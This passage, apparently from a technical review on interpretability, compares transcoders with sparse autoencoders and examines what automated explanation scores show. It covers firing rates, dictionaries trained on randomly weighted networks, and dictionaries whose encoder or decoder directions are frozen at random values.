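Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that the skip path reduced reconstruction error without affecting interpretability. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also reports lower error for transcoders with skip paths on Google's Gemma 3 models. But the improvement comes partly from moving computation into W, a dense matrix that the explanation procedure doesn't cover. A skip path would defeat the purpose of an SAE, because setting W to the identity matrix would reconstruct y perfectly without any latents. The error of a skip transcoder is therefore not directly comparable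 with that of an SAE.

### What the encoder reads

There are two natural SAEs to compare with a transcoder:

| Dictionary | Encoder reads | Decoder rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| Input SAE | x | x |
| Output SAE | y | y |
| Transcoder | x | y |

Researchers usually compare a transcoder with the output SAE, because both approximate the same vectors and so their errors are comparable. But explanation scores depend only on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the transcoder's encoder reads x while the SAE's reads y. The transcoder could score higher just because x is easier to explain than y.

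In the scores that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs on the residual stream did slightly better than SAEs on MLP outputs. A transcoder reads the MLP's input, which comes from the residual stream, so it may get a similar advantage from its position alone.

We can split a transcoder's advantage over an output SAE into two parts:

S(transcoder) − S(output SAE) = [S(transcoder) − S(input SAE)] + [S(input SAE) − S(output SAE)].

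The first bracket compares two dictionaries that take the same vectors as input but reconstruct different ones. The second compares two SAEs at different places in the network. If the second bracket accounted for the whole gap, learning the MLP's computation would have made no difference to the score.

Dunefsky and colleagues estimated the first bracket in 2024 using human judgement. They chose an input SAE so that both encoders would read the same space. They took 50 random latents from the SAE and 50 from a transcoder, both at layer 15 of Pythia-410M, and shuffled them together. They looked at the text that activated each latent most strongly, without knowing which dictionary the latent came from.

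| Judgement | Transcoder | Input SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The difference of three interpretable latents is smaller than its standard error of about four. The test therefore doesn't show that transcoders are more interpretable, though it is too small to rule out a moderate advantage.

The transcoder and SAE differed more clearly in what their latents responded to. Among the interpretable latents, 16 from the SAE but only 6 from the transcoder seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context. The remaining interpretable latents, 35 from the transcoder and 22 from the SAE, had patterns that depended on context. That is a difference of 13, with a standard error of about five.

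This makes sense because an input SAE has to represent everything in x, probably including the identity of the current token, even if the MLP doesn't use it. A transcoder only has to represent what affects y. But a transcoder wouldn't necessarily get a better automated score, because explanations like "fires on the word *return*" are among the easiest to write and apply. A dictionary full of single-word latents could score very well and still reveal little about the MLP.

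### Firing rates and dead latents

Giving two dictionaries the same number of latents and the same k doesn't fully match their firing rates. Dead latents never fire and don't get scores, so the relevant rate is the average among live latents.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which Shabalin wrote with Mateusz Piotrowski, shows how much latent firing rates can vary between transcoders trained on the same layer. They used two codebases to train transcoders with 262,000 latents and k = 64 on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. In a sample of about 200,000 tokens, 259,000 latents fired at least once in one transcoder but only 83,000 in the other, so the live latents fired on average on 0.025% of tokens in the first and 0.077% in the second. The codebases differed in several ways, including how they initialised the encoder. If one of these dictionaries had been an SAE, readers could easily have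 attributed the threefold difference to the training objective.

The share of live latents also varies widely between released transcoders. About two thirds of the way through the model, it ranges from 63% in a transcoder for Gemma 3 12B to 99% in one for Qwen 3 14B. Dead latents aren't always a problem, though. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports that 98.8% of an SAE's latents and all of a transcoder's were alive in the middle of Gemma 2 2B.

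Firing rate probably has only a small effect on scores in dictionaries that are already sparse. McDougall and colleagues scored SAE latents from the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B and found that latents firing more often are slightly less interpretable. But the gap in scores between two learned dictionaries may also be small, so a fair test should match their latents by firing rate.

The average can also depend on whether rare latents count as much as common ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* reports fuzzing scores for skip transcoders both with latents weighted equally and with latents weighted by how often they fire. The choice can matter because a small share of the latents may produce many of the activations. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, about 7% of the latents in the second half of the model closely match individual neurons, and they account for 53% of the activations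 there. If those latents scored 0.70 and the rest 0.80, the plain average would be 0.79 and the weighted average 0.75. The plain average describes a latent picked at random from the dictionary, whereas the weighted average describes one that someone is likely to encounter when reading a prompt.

### Which dictionary preserves more

An interpretability advantage is worth less if the dictionary loses more of the original computation. On this, the evidence conflicts.

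Dunefsky and colleagues replaced an MLP's output with each dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They used output SAEs, not the input SAE from the blind test. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, transcoders did as well as SAEs or better at the same sparsity, and the gap seemed to widen in larger models. But the researchers had tuned the learning rate on transcoders and reused it for SAEs, which may have disadvantaged the SAEs.

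*Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2, gives the opposite result. In Gemma 2 2B, transcoders damaged the model's predictions more than output SAEs did. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this was true at all six layers compared. Ye and colleagues found a similar result in the same model, where the SAE explained 70% of the variance and the transcoder explained 64%.

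*Gemma Scope* offers several possible reasons. Transcoders may work less well on larger models or on newer kinds of MLP. In Gemma 2, each neuron's activation is the product of two values computed from the input, while a transcoder latent computes only one. These dictionaries also use JumpReLU, an activation function that sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders.

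*DifFRACT* (2026) removes many of these differences by giving both dictionaries the same architecture and training setup. It compares them at three depths of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell], separately for the parts that process image and text. In all six cases, the transcoders matched the output SAEs or did modestly better. Transcoders therefore don't necessarily preserve less than SAEs, but a particular released pair may still differ. If the transcoder in such a pair scores higher on interpretability but reconstructs less accurately, which one is better depends on how much accuracy we would give up for readability.

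### A network whose neurons are known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which units a dictionary ought to find. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoid this problem by training a small language model on children's stories and forcing its MLPs to be sparse. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 most active stay on for each token. The neurons are easy to interpret, with an average explanation score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary model that predicts text about as well.

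They then trained an output SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and k = 8, so that either could in principle reproduce the neurons exactly. For each neuron, they took the vector it adds to the MLP's output and found the most similar decoder vector in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score about 0.23, because each neuron is matched to the best of 8,192 candidates. The transcoder also scored higher than the SAE with other values of k and other sparsity rules, so its success doesn't depend on matching the network's exact selection rule.

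Korznikov and colleagues conclude that learning a function is a better way to find a model's features than reconstructing its activations. But their result may also reflect that the features are easier to read from x than from y. In this network, each neuron's activation before the top-k step is a linear function of x. The SAE has to infer the active neurons from y, a sum of 8 out of 8,192 vectors in only 256 dimensions.

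If those vectors pointed in random directions, a silent neuron's reading would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 when 8 others are active at strength 1. With over 8,000 silent neurons, the largest false reading would be around 0.65, so the encoder would usually select a silent neuron in place of one active at half strength. An SAE could therefore learn worse directions because its encoder is too simple. Testing a more powerful encoder that still reads y would show how much of the gap this explains.

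The experiment also doesn't compare the two dictionaries' explanation scores, so it supports the claim that transcoders find more of the MLP's real parts, but not the claim that their latents are easier to explain.

### A pattern in a representation or a step in a computation

An SAE latent represents something present in a layer's activations, such as the fact that the current word is a surname. A transcoder latent represents a step in the computation, in which the MLP adds a certain vector to the residual stream when x contains a certain pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore describes SAEs as often sufficient for studying the residual stream, but transcoders as essential for studying MLPs.

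The advantage of steps is that they can be chained. Let latent i belong to one transcoder and latent j to a transcoder in a later layer. The direct contribution of i to j on a token is

zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where zᵢ is the activation of i, dᵢ is its decoder vector and eⱼ is the encoder vector of j. Only zᵢ depends on the text. The dot product is fixed by the weights, so it describes the connection for all inputs. If we use SAE latents on either side of an MLP instead, the MLP's own nonlinear computation lies between them, and the strength of their connection changes from one input to the next.

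Dunefsky and colleagues used such connections to work out what a latent in GPT-2 small responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. The connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the latent fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the examples that activate it most strongly confirmed this.

An explanation score based on activating text doesn't depend on the decoder. Suppose we freeze a trained transcoder's encoder and fit a new decoder that reconstructs the MLP's input x instead of its output y. Every latent still fires on exactly the same tokens, so it gets the same explanation and the same score, even though the latents now describe the MLP's input instead of its computation. The scores would stay the same even if we replaced the decoder with random numbers.

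A transcoder that predicts y well may not compute it the same way the MLP does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a clear and accurate transcoder may still rely on shortcuts. For example, suppose two coordinates of x are always equal in real text. The MLP computes ReLU(x₁), and a transcoder latent computes ReLU(x₂). On real text, they therefore have the same outputs and the same activating examples. Their outputs can differ only if someone changes one coordinate without the other.

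One way to detect this is to compare Jacobians, the matrices that show how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. In the example, these are (1, 0) for the MLP and (0, 1) for the transcoder, so their cosine similarity is 0. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applies this test to a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and finds a similarity of about 0.3. The latents that match individual neurons reach about 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reach about 0.05.

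Latents that don't match neurons can still be easy to interpret. In the first six layers of the same model, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the transcoder latent that best detected each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". For 75.6% of the pairs, that latent's strongest example contained the pair. For neurons, the figure was zero. Such latents make a dictionary look more interpretable, but Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents what these latents detect.

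Retraining gives another reason for doubt. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a layer 22 transcoder from a different random start, only about 8% of its 262,000 latents reappeared, and most of those matched neurons. For an output SAE with the same layer, number of latents and k, about 5% reappeared. So the problem occurs with both objectives, but it does depend on the training recipe. With JumpReLU and the other codebase, about a quarter of the latents reappeared, and most of these did not match neurons. Nobody has yet explained what those latents correspond to in the model.

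### Latents that write to several layers

A latent in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. In the formula given in *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes software for training such transcoders, the predicted MLP output at layer m is

ŷₘ = Σ Dₗ→ₘ zₗ, summed over all layers l up to m,

where zₗ contains the latents that read layer l.

This changes how many times an average score counts each feature. If several layers strengthen the same feature, separate transcoders may each learn a latent for it, and an average over all latents counts that feature several times. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one latent, so its average could be higher or lower even if both methods found the same features and described them equally well.

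Layers can also share a sparsity budget. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes choosing the most active latents across all layers, instead of k from each. During training, the middle layers come to use a larger share of the budget, and reconstruction improves. Matching two methods on their total number of active latents therefore doesn't ensure that their firing rates match in any particular layer.

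The evidence that cross-layer transcoders improve on standard ones is mostly about how compactly they describe a computation, not how well their latents score. McDougall and colleagues needed fewer cross-layer latents than standard ones to account for the same share of influence on Gemma 3 1B's prediction for one prompt. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that the two kinds behave very similarly when they replace the MLPs in an image classifier.

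A more compact description may also leave out steps that the model takes. If a feature at layer 3 affects layer 10 only through the MLPs in between, a cross-layer latent can skip them and write to layer 10 directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski found preliminary signs of a problem in two small cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Such a latent may fire on a clear set of passages but describe a connection the model doesn't have.

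## Dictionaries trained on networks with random weights

All the dictionaries compared so far learned from trained networks, so their scores can't show how much the network's training contributed. Researchers can test this by training a dictionary on a network with random weights, which processes the same text but has learned nothing. If this dictionary's latents score just as high, a high score alone isn't evidence that the network learned any structure.

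This null model is a dictionary trained on a network with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues instead use a trained network and randomise parts of the dictionary.

### Five versions of the same network

Heap and colleagues ran the test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each token enters such a network as an embedding, a vector that the network looks up in a table. The five versions of each model differ in their weights and embeddings:

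| Version | Weights | Embedding of a token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | The same kind of noise | A fixed random vector |
| Step 0 | The model's own weights before training | A fixed random vector |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector at every occurrence |

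The noise control removes the structure of the text instead of the training. In the random networks, the word "small" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so an SAE can find a direction for it. In the control, "small" gets a new vector each time, so the activations carry no information about which word it is. If a latent still scored well, its score would come from the explanation procedure.

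For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at several depths, using 100 million tokens of web text. The SAEs have 64 latents per dimension and keep the 32 most active on each token, so average firing rates match across versions unless one has more dead latents. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE and scored them, mainly by fuzzing. They report the results as ROC curves, which plot the share of correctly marked passages that the scorer accepts against the share of wrongly marked passages it accepts. AUROC is the area under this curve.

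In Pythia-410M, the curves for the trained network and the three random ones lie close together and well above the control's. The detection results are similar. In the smaller models, the curves get worse in deeper layers.

The gap between trained and random networks does not widen in larger models. Scores rise with model size in every version except the control, so random networks improve too. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained network's curves get worse in the later layers. Part of the rise may come from the dictionaries, which grow from 32,768 latents in the smallest model to 262,144 in the largest. Both have 32 latents active per token, so the average firing rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that latents in larger dictionaries are more specific.

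A sample of 100 latents can miss small differences. The paper shows 16 latents from the trained Pythia-6.9B in detail, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.11. At that spread, a difference of 0.03 between two SAEs could easily be chance. But the pattern held when Heap and colleagues trained some SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size and the number of active latents for Pythia-160M.

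The scores also barely depended on the quality of the dictionary. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active latents per token reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the standard SAEs, but their latents scored about the same.

### How many tokens a latent fires on

Similar scores could still hide different latents. Heap and colleagues suspected that random networks yield mostly latents for individual words, so they measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over the vocabulary. They took the passages that activate the latent most, added up its activation on each distinct token v, and divided by the total to get a share p(v). The token entropy is

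H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Suppose a latent's activations in these passages total 80, with 40 on "growth", 20 on "trade", 10 on "jobs" and 10 on "markets". The shares are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. With base-2 logarithms, the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, the same as for an even spread over about 3.4 tokens. If all 80 fell on "growth", the entropy would be 0. The published values seem to use a rescaled version, since they stay below 1 even for latents that fire on many different tokens.

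Entropy rises with depth in the trained networks, but in the random networks it tends to be lower and doesn't rise. The table shows the latents that Heap and colleagues sampled from two middle layers of Pythia-6.9B, for the trained network and the random one that keeps the trained embeddings.

| Network | Layer | What the latent fires on | Token entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | "hand" | 0.030 | 0.917 |
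| Random | 12 | "unted", as in "undaunted" and "headhunted" | 0.025 | 0.926 |
| Random | 16 | "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
| Random | 16 | "blind" | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Trained | 12 | File names and paths | 0.443 | 0.839 |
| Trained | 12 | Prepositions, mostly in Spanish | 0.164 | 0.967 |
| Trained | 16 | House numbers in addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained | 16 | Words about funerals | 0.544 | 0.867 |

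The random network's latents fire on a particular string of letters regardless of its meaning. The "blind" latent fires on the word whether it refers to blind people, blind marking or a hide for watching birds. In the version with random embeddings, one latent fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and Stark Raving Solutions.

Some of these scores are poor measures of the explanations' quality. The "blind" latent is about as simple as the "record" latent, but the explainer described it as responding to various nouns, and it scored 0.30 lower. The explanation for the "unted" latent is wrongly about the token "ol", yet it scored 0.926. A latent from layer 20 fires on "times", but its explanation, about "rise" and "lock", scored 0.910. Similarly, in the trained network, a latent that fires on "Kre" in surnames scored 0.961 with an explanation about the prefix "Re".

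One possible reason is that a scorer that sees several test passages together can notice the same fragment recurring between the marks, and could then answer correctly whatever the explanation says. The control's latents have no such repeated fragment, and the 16 shown in the paper score 0.49 on average. Chen's test of replacing each explanation with a shuffled one would show whether this happens. If it does, fuzzing gives single-token latents an even greater advantage than their simplicity would justify.

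Token entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers has an entropy of 0, although it depends on context. The control's latents have high entropy and no discernible meaning. Entropy and score are therefore more informative together. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tend to score worse. The trained network also has latents with both high entropy and high scores, such as one from layer 20 that fires on the names of film stars, with an entropy of 0.639 and a score of 0.900. An average score doesn't show this difference. The trained network's average may even be lowered by the more varied latents in its later layers, if they are harder to describe in a sentence.

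### Why random weights leave something to find

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose a layer's input follows the superposition formula, written as x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the feature directions, z holds the strengths, and ε is a little noise. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the output is

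Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The features in z are the same as before and just as sparse, and only their directions have changed. For example, three features can fit into two dimensions along directions 120° apart. If W doubles the first coordinate, these directions become (2, 0), (−1, √3/2) and (−1, −√3/2), so each feature still has its own direction.

Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, for which this algebra doesn't hold. Heap and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 points from three sparse features in two dimensions and passed them through a random two-layer MLP. When plotted, the input points lie along arms that correspond to the features. The output had the same arms, with fewer points between them than in the input. This suggests the other explanation, that random layers amplify sparse structure or even create it.

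To test this, they made synthetic data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features present at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. They trained SAEs on both datasets, before and after passing them through a random MLP, and measured how sparse the latents could be for a given quality of reconstruction. Before the MLP, the synthetic data could be reconstructed from much sparser latents than the noise could. After it, the difference was small, because the MLP's output had a fairly sparse structure whatever the input. Passing pretrained word vectors through a random MLP also made them easier to reconstruct from a few latents.

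Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or amplification matters more for Pythia. But sparsity that a network creates from noise can't make a latent readable, because no description of the text can predict activations that don't depend on the text. Unlike the control, the random networks have a fixed vector for each token, so their activations depend on the text. Preservation must therefore contribute, although amplification could make the tokens' directions easier to find.

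The residual stream makes preservation easy, because it starts as the token's embedding and each layer only adds to it. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAEs for the largest model have about five latents per token. A dictionary of that size could score well by doing little more than identifying the current token.

### A one-layer network with shuffled weights

Two years earlier, Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar null model and reached a more favourable conclusion. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer transformer, then trained a dictionary on the shuffled network's MLP. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. They concluded that training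 gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

Human ratings supported this conclusion, but the automated scores did not. When Claude predicted activations from its own explanations, the median score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that average automated scores can distinguish trained networks from random ones.

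Bricken and colleagues found the reason by dividing the latents into two groups. They called a latent "single token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from the top of its range. The shuffled network had more single-token latents, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest, which made them very easy to score. Among the remaining latents, those from the trained network scored higher, while those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

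An average can hide such a difference completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that single-token latents score 0.95 in both networks, while the others score 0.75 in the trained network and 0.55 in the random one. If single-token latents make up 20% of the trained network's dictionary and 60% of the random one's, the averages are

0.2 · 0.95 + 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.79 and 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.55 = 0.79.

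The trained network's latents are at least as good in each group, but the overall scores are equal.

Another automated test did distinguish the trained network from the shuffled one. Claude used each explanation to judge which tokens the latent or neuron makes more likely to come next, where guessing scores 0.5. The median score was 0.74 for the trained network's latents, 0.53 for its neurons and 0.5 for the shuffled network's latents. The last score is expected, because shuffled output weights give a latent no sensible effect on the next token, so the test measures something that only training can supply.

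### Looking for a board position

Single-token latents are less useful if the thing to detect isn't written in the text. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, 2024) used networks that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The game transcripts list only the moves, but the trained networks represent the current board. The researchers could therefore specify in advance what a good dictionary should contain, such as a latent for "there is a knight on f3".

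Their coverage measure looks for the best latent for each such property g in a list G:

Coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F₁(i, t, g), summed over all g in G,

where the maximum is over all latents i and thresholds t. F₁ combines precision P, the share of the latent's firings that are correct, with recall R, the share of cases that it catches:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 300 positions, and a latent fires only in the 30 where the knight has just moved there. As a detector of a knight on f3, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its F₁ is 0.18. "Fires when a knight moves to f3" would still be an accurate explanation and could get a high interpretability score.

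A second measure, board reconstruction, tests how well latents with a precision of at least 0.95 can rebuild whole positions from games that weren't used to select those latents. SAEs trained on versions of the networks with random weights did worse than those trained on the real networks.

This is good evidence that the trained networks' dictionaries contain something learned, but it doesn't show that a typical latent reflects anything learned. Karvonen and colleagues report that many latents, even in the trained networks, reflect surface properties such as particular tokens. Coverage counts only the best latent for each property, so it leaves these out, whereas an average interpretability score includes them all. As the researchers point out, the result also depends on their list of properties.

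### A disagreement over Pythia-1B

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, presents the most direct challenge to Heap and colleagues. A March 2025 update compared SAEs trained on the initial and final versions of Pythia-1B. The SAEs trained on the final version generally scored significantly higher, except on targeted probe perturbation (TPP). That test removes the latents most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category gets worse while classifiers for other categories stay accurate.

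The exception is weak evidence. Karvonen and colleagues note that classifiers on the random network start from a much lower accuracy, which can make the comparison misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin finds that TPP fails several reliability checks at its standard settings and recommends against using it to evaluate SAEs at all.

Most of the other tests were designed to compare SAEs on the same network, and some require knowledge that a random network lacks. One tries to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about the language spoken there. Another removes knowledge of biology and counts only questions the model could answer beforehand. Low scores on these tests show that the random network has learned nothing, but they don't show that its latents are harder to explain.

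The suite's automated interpretability test is closer to what Heap and colleagues measured. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in a later paper, also called *SAEBench*. GPT-4o mini explains 1,000 latents and predicts which of 14 passages activate each one. Ten of the passages are random, so for a rare latent, answering "no" every time would give an accuracy of about 71%. This makes the scores hard to compare with an AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5. The test otherwise resembles detection, on which Heap and colleagues found that trained and random versions of the same model scored similarly, so switching from fuzzing to detection can't by itself explain the disagreement. The weaker scorer, the different test passages or the SAEs themselves may also contribute.

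### Metric, size and data

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the metrics. Latents that fire on a single token raise the average explanation score, but trained networks do better on tests of whether latents track a board position, have a sensible effect on the next token, or can be explained well when they fire on many tokens.

Model depth and dictionary size both affect the comparison between trained and random networks. A deeper network has more layers in which training can move its representations away from individual words, so the difference in token entropy can grow even if the difference in scores doesn't. Bricken and colleagues found that single-token latents were also common in small dictionaries for their trained network, but that in larger dictionaries these split into latents for the same token in different contexts. A small dictionary can therefore make a trained network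 look more like a random one than it is.

The data matters as well. An Othello transcript uses only 60 tokens, one for each square outside the starting four, and a full game uses each once, so the average token is far more common than most words in web text. A random network therefore has few rare tokens to pass on from Othello games, but tens of thousands from web text. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also reports that far more latents are active at once in an Othello network than in language models, especially in the middle layers. Because the board-game experiment changes both the metric and the data, it can't show which produced the gap. Scoring its random dictionaries by fuzzing as well would separate the two.

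## Dictionaries with parts frozen at random values

Heap and colleagues randomised the network, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and froze parts of the dictionary at random values. If a dictionary scores just as well without learning its directions, a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the network's features.

### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues began with synthetic data, where they knew which features an SAE ought to find. They drew 3,200 random directions of length 1 in a space of 100 dimensions and built activation vectors by the superposition formula, with about 20 features present at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents with about 20 active, so it could in principle match the features one for one. They measured reconstruction by the explained variance,

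1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average vector. To see whether an SAE had recovered a feature, they took the highest cosine between the feature's direction and any decoder vector.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE architectures explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8. The fourth architecture, TopK, keeps exactly k latents on every token and recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

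They then made the frequencies more realistic, ranging from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

The uneven frequencies account for part of this gap between reconstruction and recovery. The most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the other features. The version with equal frequencies is the stronger evidence because no small group of features dominates the activations.

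The synthetic space is also very crowded. If 20 features are present at strength 1, reading along the direction of an absent feature gives values with a standard deviation of about √20/√100, or 0.45. About 40 absent features would then read above 1, twice the number of features actually present. With the proportions of the SAEs described below (160 features present out of 73,728, in 2,304 dimensions), the same calculation would give only about five such false readings if the features were equally strong. Recovery may therefore be easier in a real network than in this test, although TopK's success shows that it is possible here too.

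Real features also tend to occur together, whereas the synthetic ones were independent. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark whose synthetic features are correlated. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other SAEs, even though every SAE explained at least 77% of the variance.

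### Three partly random dictionaries

For the main experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text. Each SAE has 73,728 latents. They compared full training with three restricted versions:

| Version | What stays random | What training can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every decoder direction | The encoder and all biases |
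| Soft-frozen decoder | Each decoder direction keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, the biases, and the decoder within this limit |
| Frozen encoder | Every encoder direction | The activation thresholds and the decoder |

In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move only a limited distance from its random starting value. If a training step takes a direction past that limit, the training code moves it back to the limit. The idea came from observing the training of an ordinary SAE. After 5% of its training, the SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training, and suspect that SAEs reconstruct activations mainly by making small adjustments to random directions.

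The paper also uses "random" in two senses. Some dictionaries start from directions drawn uniformly, and others from directions drawn with the same covariance as real activations, which favours directions in which the network's activations vary most. The main results for the frozen decoder use the second kind because it reconstructs better. With uniform directions, the explained variance of the JumpReLU version falls from 0.58 to 0.46. The frozen decoder in the main results therefore contains some information about the trained network before the dictionary is trained.

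### The results for each version

The table shows averages over three runs, with about 160 latents active per token. Probing measures how well a simple classifier detects a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the activations of one or five latents. Editing is the score on RAVEL, the SAEBench test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says is spoken there.

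| Architecture | Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU | Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU | Frozen encoder | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| BatchTopK | Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
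| BatchTopK | Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| BatchTopK | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single baseline achieves all three scores. Among the BatchTopK dictionaries, the 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scores only 0.55 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing but 0.66 on probing.

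The raw scores also understate the differences, because none of them has a baseline of 0. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing. RAVEL's editing score averages two numbers, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5. Relative to these baselines, the BatchTopK frozen decoder retains 87% of the fully trained SAE's advantage on one-latent probing, but only about a quarter on editing. The frozen encoder retains around 62% on both.

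Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests across two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama 3 8B, including both kinds of random start. Full training did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. On editing, the soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse than full training in its six comparisons, while dictionaries with a fully frozen part were significantly worse in 20 of 24. With only three runs per version, the tests could easily miss a real difference.

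The additional layers provide little evidence about editing because all versions, including the fully trained ones, score between 0.48 and 0.53 there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* therefore treats layer 12 as the informative case.

### Scores that don't involve the decoder

Explanation scores depend only on the encoder, so freezing the decoder doesn't directly affect them. Training can still change every encoder direction, which means the explainer is describing learned units. Probing has the same limitation because its classifier uses only the latents' activations. High scores on either test show that an SAE can learn useful encoder directions even when its decoder directions are random.

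Editing requires the decoder to turn the edited latents back into an activation vector. The frozen decoder loses most of its advantage in this task.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points to another causal test on which a dictionary with a frozen decoder does much worse than trained ones. The test comes from *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) and uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The researcher tries to change one property, such as the name that the model should output, by removing some active latents and adding others. The researcher then compares the result with the effect of replacing the whole activation vector with one from a sentence that has the new property.

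Makelov and colleagues count how many latents each edit changes, because any set of random directions can produce a desired edit if researchers can change enough of them. Counting the changes may be why their test separates random from learned decoders more clearly than RAVEL does in most layers.

### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

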